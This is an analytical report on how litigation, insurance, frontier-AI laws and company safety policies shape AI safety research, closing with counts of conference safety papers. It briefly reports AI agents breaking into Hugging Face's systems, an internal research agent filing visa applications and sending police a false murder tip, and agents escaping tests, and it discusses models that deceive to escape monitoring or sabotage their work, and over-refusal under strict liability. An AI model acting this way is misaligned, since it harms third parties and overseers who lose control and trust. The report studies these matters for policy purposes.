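Courts have so far dealt mostly with harm to individual users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued too, and CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

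Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, three years after investors valued it at $1 billion. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed the filing only partly to lawsuits, blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million, so anyone with an unsettled claim may recover little. The company planned a court-supervised sale by the end of the year.

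OpenAI faces many more cases. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. They allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model early to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to do so. They also allege that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing.

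*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. California has combined many of the earlier private suits into one proceeding. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family has sued over advice on epilepsy medication.

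The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They cite, for example, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A public promise of safety research has therefore become a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer might now advise a company to promise less.

The states also warn about AI agents that act against their users' wishes, citing OpenAI's disclosures about its agents breaking into Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents. Liability has therefore begun to extend to loss of control, the field's original concern, at least when an escape has an identifiable victim.

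### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

After the first suits, Character.AI added pop-up messages that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took effect by 25 November. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued.

The timing of these changes is consistent with lawsuits having caused them, but other pressures could also explain them. Democratic senators were investigating Character.AI in 2025, and the company had hired a new chief executive partly to improve its reputation for safety. Character.AI announced the ban on open-ended chats a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI had also withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raine case.

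The evidence that lawsuits changed research is weaker. Pop-ups and age limits need little new science. Researchers were testing whether models flatter their users before Garcia sued, although later cases may have increased spending on that work. Strauss and colleagues found that few company papers dealt with high-stakes uses, which gives no sign of a surge in published work, but companies may have done more in private.

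### When research becomes evidence

*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that American courts can admit a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that it knew about a danger or could have foreseen it. The threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage companies from doing safety research instead of encouraging it.

Suppose the $2 million project from the earlier example halves the chance of an accident. But if an accident still happens, the project's report shows that the company knew about the flaw, and a jury doubles the damages to $1 billion. The expected cost of an accident is then 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, the same as without the project, so the company is $2 million worse off for having done the research.

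Ignorance does not fully protect a company, because courts in negligence cases also consider what a careful developer would have found out. A developer that skipped a test its competitors all run would look careless. Liability is therefore likely to encourage standard tests and discourage open-ended searches for dangers that nobody else has looked for. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling in AI, because society depends on developers to discover risks that are still poorly understood, such as loss of control.

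The threat of lawsuits also discourages investigations after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that lawyers can be "more attractive than safety engineers" to insurers and their customers when both want to limit liability. In cyber insurance, there is evidence that companies bury findings about what went wrong instead of sharing them to prevent the next attack.

Social media companies provide a precedent. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research, including studies of Instagram's effect on teenage girls' body image. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* refers to thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media platforms of harming children's mental health. In September 2025 former researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted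 research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

Plaintiffs also allege that Meta stopped a 2020 experiment after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says it stopped the experiment because the method was flawed. The experiment ended before most of the lawsuits began, so fear of bad publicity might explain the decision better than fear of being sued.

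A defendant might dislike such experiments because a good one can separate the effects of an app from the effects of a troubled home, which is what a plaintiff needs. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, for example, describes an argument about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

Testing a model's safeguards can break a company's terms of use and perhaps the law, so outside researchers have asked for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a paper on whether telling a model to ignore its safety directions violates the main US law against hacking. A company could offer this protection by promising not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and reports the results responsibly.

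Keeping a company's own findings out of court is harder to justify. Developers could investigate more freely, but injured people might lose their best evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports anonymous reports to a government database of incidents, and warns against blanket immunity for companies that meet a safety standard. Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing developers for ignorance, for example with extra damages if they did not try to discover and disclose the harm they caused, or did not hire independent investigators.

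### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurance could combine some of these incentives, but insurers are wary of AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a move, apparently under way, to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies and sell separate policies for them. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to sell these, and that older kinds of policy may still cover some claims like those against Character.AI.

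Catastrophic risks are the least likely to be insured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls it "all but guaranteed" that insurers will exclude disasters such as attacks with biological weapons if a compulsory scheme lets them. Insurers would then press developers to prevent frequent, modest harms, but no one would press them in the same way to prevent rare, enormous ones.

Insurers may also favour research whose results they can check. In Shavell's model, they reward precautions they can verify cheaply, such as a safety device, more readily than good behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a developer had run a standard test for dangerous medical advice, but would find it much harder to judge whether a team had made progress on detecting deception in future models. Insurance could therefore strengthen the preference for measurable work that Wentworth complains about.

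### The strict liability debate of 2026

Strict liability gained support in October 2026 after more incidents with AI agents. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal research agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Little harm followed, but Anthropic apparently learned of the incidents only months later, when it searched its records.

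Weil argues that negligence is poorly suited to behaviour like this. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent what a model will do, a court cannot name the precaution its developer should have taken. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, giving it a reason to consider whether to release the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent, and quotes a British judge's remark, about a cricket ground that endangered passers-by, that people should not play there at all if they could not do so without substantial risk.

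Kahn mentions three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could reduce open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Open-source development could shrink because developers cannot control what people do with a model that anyone can download. AI companies that have to pay for their customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work themselves.

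Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would block too much. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for a harmless purpose but could help an attacker. A strictly liable developer would pay if the user attacked someone but would receive only a small part of the benefit from any worthwhile use, so it would have a strong reason to refuse. Ramakrishnan also thinks lawyers and compliance staff would have less influence under strict liability, because they could no longer argue that good testing might save the company in court.

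As a compromise, Ramakrishnan proposes that a model's behaviour should sometimes be enough to get a negligence case to a jury. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the plaintiff would not need further evidence of carelessness. This would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness, because many outside experts used to work for the frontier developers or depend on them for access to models.

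Liability also appeals to some opponents of regulation. In September 2026 Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, told companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits alone are not enough, and that the law should also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

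The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they take an AI developer to court (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules in Europe after the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The liability would cover an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Developers would have a stronger financial reason to study why agents escape, but the incentive would stop growing once the possible damage exceeded what they could pay.

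## How safety rules turn research methods into compliance work

Lawsuits usually follow an injury, but a regulator can require a company to look for dangers before it releases a product. Compliance work is the research, testing and documentation a company does to meet such a requirement. The new laws for frontier developers are mostly about catastrophic risk, which is a reason to doubt the redirection claim's assumption that compliance work draws effort away from existential risk. Lawmakers also took many of the methods in these laws from safety researchers. The clearest example is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause catastrophic harm, for instance with weapons or cyberattacks.

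### From a research question to a legal report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The quickest test is a set of written questions about laboratory work. Correct answers show that the model can give accurate information, but not that a beginner could use it. A human uplift study tests that more directly. For example, 100 volunteers might attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, 50 with only the internet and 50 with the model as well. If 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second succeed, the model has doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%.

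The experiment cannot show whether a doubling is too dangerous, so companies set a threshold in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

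Thresholds set by company policy increased research on a catastrophic risk before any law required it. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It switched on this level of protection in May 2025.

Lawmakers then made frameworks compulsory. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, opens with a finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. When a large developer releases a new model, it must now publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, in which the uplift study that began as an experiment takes up a few lines. The act's full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

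In this case the method came before the legal duty, so the law cannot have drawn researchers to the subject. But it can still affect which versions of the method they develop next.

### What the rules require and since when

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms from the most powerful capabilities. The European Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties in the first year. Its AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

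A voluntary code of practice spells out how to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide to the code's text, warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

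California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The version of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate has nearly the same wording as SB 53. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

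| | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computation used in training | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Fullest duties fall on | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue over $500m | Developers with revenue over $500m |
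| Risks to assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer identifies | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | Same as California |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developer reports how far it used them | Same as California |
| Reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
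| Largest fine | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

The state laws require each developer to publish a framework, follow it and tell the truth about it, but let the developer choose the tests and thresholds. The European code is much more demanding. Developers have to use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they have written down and justified.

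The penalties differ even more than the duties. California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would hardly matter to it financially. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the European limit, which would be about $2 billion for a company that took in revenue at that rate for a full year. The AI Office can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

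Whether it will do so is uncertain. The Commission says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and plans to use its powers when these are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate for the work. If few officials can read the evaluations critically, a company gains little legally from improving them in ways those officials would not notice.

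### Which harms the rules put first

Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In 2026, the EU postponed most of these high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. Discrimination audits of hiring software are therefore not yet required, while duties to address risks from biological weapons and loss of control are already enforceable.

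If the redirection claim were right and regulation had pulled companies towards lesser harms, the rules on hiring software should have come first, but nearly the reverse happened. At the frontier developers, a good deal of compliance work is also work on catastrophic risk, so a critic who counts all of it as lost to the field's original purpose overstates the loss.

The companies' own frameworks have a similar scope. Silva finds that most have no trigger for discrimination, so a model could treat racial groups very differently without setting off any safeguard. There are two exceptions. Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use. Silva argues that frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations affect which research gets funded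 and published. That is plausible, but the conference papers Silva counted offer little evidence of it so far, since very few were about dangerous capabilities. Companies may report such work in documents for regulators and customers instead.

The European code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also tells developers to consider discrimination, privacy and public mental health when they list possible risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most powerful capabilities and could have a significant effect across the European market. Bias in an ordinary hiring tool would probably not meet the first condition.

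Catastrophic risk is much broader than existential risk. California's definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that studied only how to prevent incidents of that size could comply without asking whether a future system might permanently escape human control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and a known danger meets that standard more easily than a speculative one.

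Even so, some of the provisions come straight from the field's original worry. Large developers in California have to assess the risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also report any case in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt, so a company can build a deceptive model for an experiment (a "model organism") without reporting each deception to the state.

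The code more directly encourages work on the topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. It lists model organisms as an evaluation method, and its possible safeguards include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of AI agents and techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. These are optional examples, so a company can choose something easier. But a safety team that wants money for such work can now point to an official document that recommends it.

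### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Less than eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic replaced the policy that had done much to inspire it. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A published "roadmap" sets safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The policy also requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

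Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

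The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competition and growth. Some safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

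GovAI identifies a collective action problem as the main justification for Anthropic changing its old promises. The danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. This is also a commercial argument, since falling behind means losing customers. Anthropic could have kept the promises on paper by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. It said it rejected that option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

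Critics saw Anthropic's new policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle, but still expects the policy, the roadmap and the risk reports to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

Later revisions addressed some objections. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it to, which is weaker than the original promise that it would pause. Another update that month allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth revision in just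 over three months.

The rewrite is good evidence that competition weakens promises to stop, but much weaker evidence of a change in research topics, because the roadmap includes ambitious projects on information security, automated attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards, and checks on whether its models behave as intended. A company can keep its safety researchers on the same problems while making their findings less likely to delay a product.

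### Whether the law replaced the promises

Anthropic now addresses the legal requirements in separate documents, including one called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. A careful lawyer would therefore put only promises the company is confident it can keep in the document the state enforces, and leave the ambitious ones in a document that Anthropic itself calls voluntary.

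The timing fits that explanation, but no direct evidence supports it. Anthropic welcomed the laws in California, New York and Europe as the kind of result its policy had aimed for, and complained that governments had done too little. The competitive pressure it described would have existed without SB 53.

The state laws set minimum requirements, mainly for openness. A company that never wanted a framework must now publish one. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It also may not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to promise to stop at any particular level of danger. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed.

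Europe's minimum requirements are stricter. A developer may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, which preserves part of the conditional promise Anthropic made in 2023. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule's strictness depends on the AI Office. But a company cannot simply drop thresholds it finds inconvenient, because for each of the four main dangers it must set at least one measurable level of risk that its model has not yet reached.

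### Outside evaluators

The rules have also increased demand for outside evaluators. Under the European code, a company needs qualified outsiders to test a new model unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have enough time, information and computing power to do the work.

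The code also protects other researchers. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour that outside researchers had requested, at least for evaluators the companies select.

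Two developers went further in late 2026. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other groups in November.

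Neither California nor New York requires anything like this, so compliance with their laws cannot explain it. The companies may have wanted to restore trust after the year's incidents with AI agents, or to influence what later laws would require. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, which makes them more useful for studying loss of control than visitors who only run a standard benchmark. But they work on terms that the company agreed to, and no law prevents the company from offering worse terms next year.

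### Tests that are easy to check

Regulators need evidence they can verify, which may favour some research over equally valuable work. The European code calls for measurable risk levels and for evaluations that others can reproduce. A set of 500 questions about viruses easily meets both conditions, but an investigation of whether a model would behave differently if it were powerful enough to disobey doesn't meet either very well.

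In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its safety policy, and its policy page still lists the shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One set of evaluations finished three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. An auditor could find the delay by checking dates, but only a skilled researcher would notice that techniques were missing. That omission matters far more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk from both was small, and doubled the interval between evaluations to six months partly to avoid rushed work.

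The roadmap has a similar weakness, because outsiders can check that a company has launched a project much more easily than they can check that the project made anyone safer. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had announced that it had met two of the goals, to launch some ambitious security projects and to finish an internal report. It did replace the security goal with more detailed ones.

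The European code anticipates part of this problem. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as fixed tests, and evaluators must guard against models that deliberately perform badly. Developers also have to estimate when their future models will reach the next level of risk, which gives them a legal reason to study systems that do not exist yet. How much this helps depends on whether the AI Office rewards companies for honest, uncertain answers or prefers tidy scores.

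Judgement becomes more important as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This uncertainty led to more research on misalignment, because Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

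### Time spent on documents

Staff who write reports for regulators cannot spend the same hours on experiments. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, raised this objection to an early version of the European code. It predicted that reviewing each framework every six months would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources" into redundant documents. The final code requires a review at least every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes.

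The prediction came from an interested party and included no estimate of the hours. The same paper opposed a proposal that companies commit a fixed percentage of engineering time to the work, arguing that it would lock in current methods. That may be true, but the rule would also have protected safety staff from being moved to other projects. Without figures from the companies, nobody outside them can tell how much research time compliance takes.

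The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If a company put five people on each of the four main risks for that long, testing a model would take roughly 400 working days, or a little under two years of one person's time. That is little for a company with thousands of employees but could be a large part of a small safety team's year. Much of it might not be extra work, because the leading developers were already running such tests.

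Writing the framework may take less time than companies feared, because METR has put a sample, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), in the public domain for developers to adapt. A shared template saves researchers' time, but it also makes it easier for a company to produce a respectable document without thinking hard about its own models.

### Lobbying over the rules

Companies have tried to weaken safety rules at every level of government. France proposed adding general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, then about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for them, though the rules survived. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects France's reversal to the rise of the French developer Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former government minister, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral".

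New York's law passed with lighter requirements because of pressure from the technology industry, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors still celebrated a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Losing the audits matters most for research, because mandatory audits would have given independent evaluators steady work that did not depend on a developer's goodwill.

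Anthropic has supported regulation more openly than most companies, but its proposal disappointed many safety advocates. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

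Under the leaked draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had explained in February that such proof would be hard to get, because even from its own laboratory trial it could not determine how much its models would help someone make a biological weapon. A rule like this lets the company go ahead when the evidence is ambiguous.

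Congress was considering three other major proposals in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that all three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator refused approval when the evidence was unclear, an ambiguous laboratory trial would delay the product, giving the developer a commercial reason to pay for a better trial.

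## What safety researchers published between 2020 and 2026

The fourth premise of the redirection claim is that safety researchers' agenda moved away from existential risk. Published papers are the best public record of that agenda. Two of the main studies of those papers seem to contradict each other, mostly because they sort papers differently. Silva finds hardly any safety papers about catastrophe, while Strauss and colleagues find that company research still follows the concerns of people who feared extinction.

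### Counting safety papers at ten conferences

Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. Silva used a language model to sort the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. A paper counted as safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper that only made an image classifier more dependable counted as reliability.

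The first pass was designed to keep doubtful cases, and it left 8,374 possible safety and ethics papers. Another version of the model read these, discarded papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, and gave each of the rest one main topic. That produced 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

To check the results, Silva repeated both steps on samples with a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first step, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough at the second. The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 77% of the papers passed that test and the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the authors then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model on 96 of them. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models may have made. A large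 trend can survive errors like these, but one wrong label could double the count for a topic with a single paper.

The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, 126 in the next two years together, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over this period, so safety papers' share of all accepted papers grew more slowly than their number, from 0.5% to 6.4%. About 85% of the safety papers appeared in 2024 and 2025. Researchers need months to write a paper and get it accepted, so this timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But ChatGPT gave researchers a new kind of system to study and also brought commercial money into the field, and the dates alone cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

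### What the papers were about

| Main topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model withstand hostile inputs | 127 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 |
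| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI whose work people struggle to check | 113 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful or biased outputs | 91 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of ideal rational agents | 37 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead their overseers | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe | 11 |
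| Model organisms | Build flawed models to study the flaw | 3 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 2 |
| Biorisk | Reduce the danger of biological weapons | 1 |
| Five other topics | Monitoring, auditing, policy, strategy, AI welfare | 59 |

In Silva's count, 72% of the papers are on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, while only 28 papers (1.3%) are on scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control or biorisk.

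Each paper was given only one main topic, and the 1.3% includes only papers whose main topic was one of the four. A paper on detecting whether a model plans to deceive people by looking at its internals concerns both interpretability and deception, but it may count only as interpretability. A paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent probably counts as red-teaming, though it also concerns chemical weapons. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations, multi-agent safety and model organisms to the four topics gives 200 papers, or 9%. Adding interpretability as well gives 961, or 44%. The share of safety research that concerns the field's original worry could therefore be put at anywhere from about 1% to nearly half, depending on which topics are included.

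The choice of venues also affects the counts for the smallest topics. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints, industry reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test of whether models can help with cyberattacks is a benchmark, so researchers might well submit it to one of those tracks. Companies also report such tests in the documents they publish with new models, so there is surely more work on dangerous capabilities than 11 papers.

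### A share that collapsed and a number that did not

Silva reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical topic in the table, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This drop is not strong evidence that researchers abandoned the topic, because the number of papers, calculated by multiplying each share by that year's total, followed a very different trend.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
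|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations papers | 6 | 8 |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations papers per 10,000 accepted | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The number of papers rose slightly. The six-year total is 37, including 23 published in the four years between the first and last, or about six a year. The theorists published at these conferences about as often as before, while the rest of the field grew.

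The 2020 counts are also too small to support strong conclusions. If the conferences had rejected three of that year's six theory papers, their share would have been about 10% instead of 17.6%. Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

The number of agent foundations papers held steady, but jobs could still have drawn some newcomers away from theory. Agent foundations would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share. Across the conferences as a whole, it fell from 8.6 to 4.0 of every 10,000 papers.

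In 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute closed and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shifted from technical research to communications and policy. Both had supported work on the risk of human extinction from AI. Counts of conference papers don't clearly reflect either change, because people who worry about extinction have often published outside conferences.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) started with peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because new safety research often appears first as preprints and blog posts. Their 1,780 safety papers include work on AI systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and "mesa-optimisation", in which a system develops a goal of its own during training. These topics are close to the field's oldest fears. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh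 chose the laboratories and researchers from earlier surveys of the field, so their collection shows that such research exists but not how common it is.

Interpretability followed a similar pattern to agent foundations, on a larger scale. Counted together with a little work on monitoring models, it fell from 56% of Silva's safety papers to 33%, while the number of papers rose from 19 to about 417. Work on attacking, restraining and testing models grew fastest, from 18% of safety papers to 60%, or from about six papers to about 770. Much of this work is useful to a company that sells a chatbot. Its growth is the best evidence in the conference data for the fourth premise, but it supports a weaker version of that premise, in which the field shifted towards work with commercial uses without publishing fewer papers on the older topics.

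### Few company papers on the subjects of lawsuits

If fear of lawsuits had redirected published research, company papers should deal with the things people sue over. Strauss and colleagues tested something close to this. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, covering January 2020 to March 2025, from an open research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each paper had an author at one of five companies or six universities. The researchers used a keyword search and a language model to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They separately searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words about risky uses and business liabilities.

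Strauss and colleagues found such words in 4% of the company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the university papers (217 of 3,578). These are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research. The totals add up to less than 9,439 because they divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

| Subject | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers | University, per 1,000 | Company, per 1,000 |
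|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | Disinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
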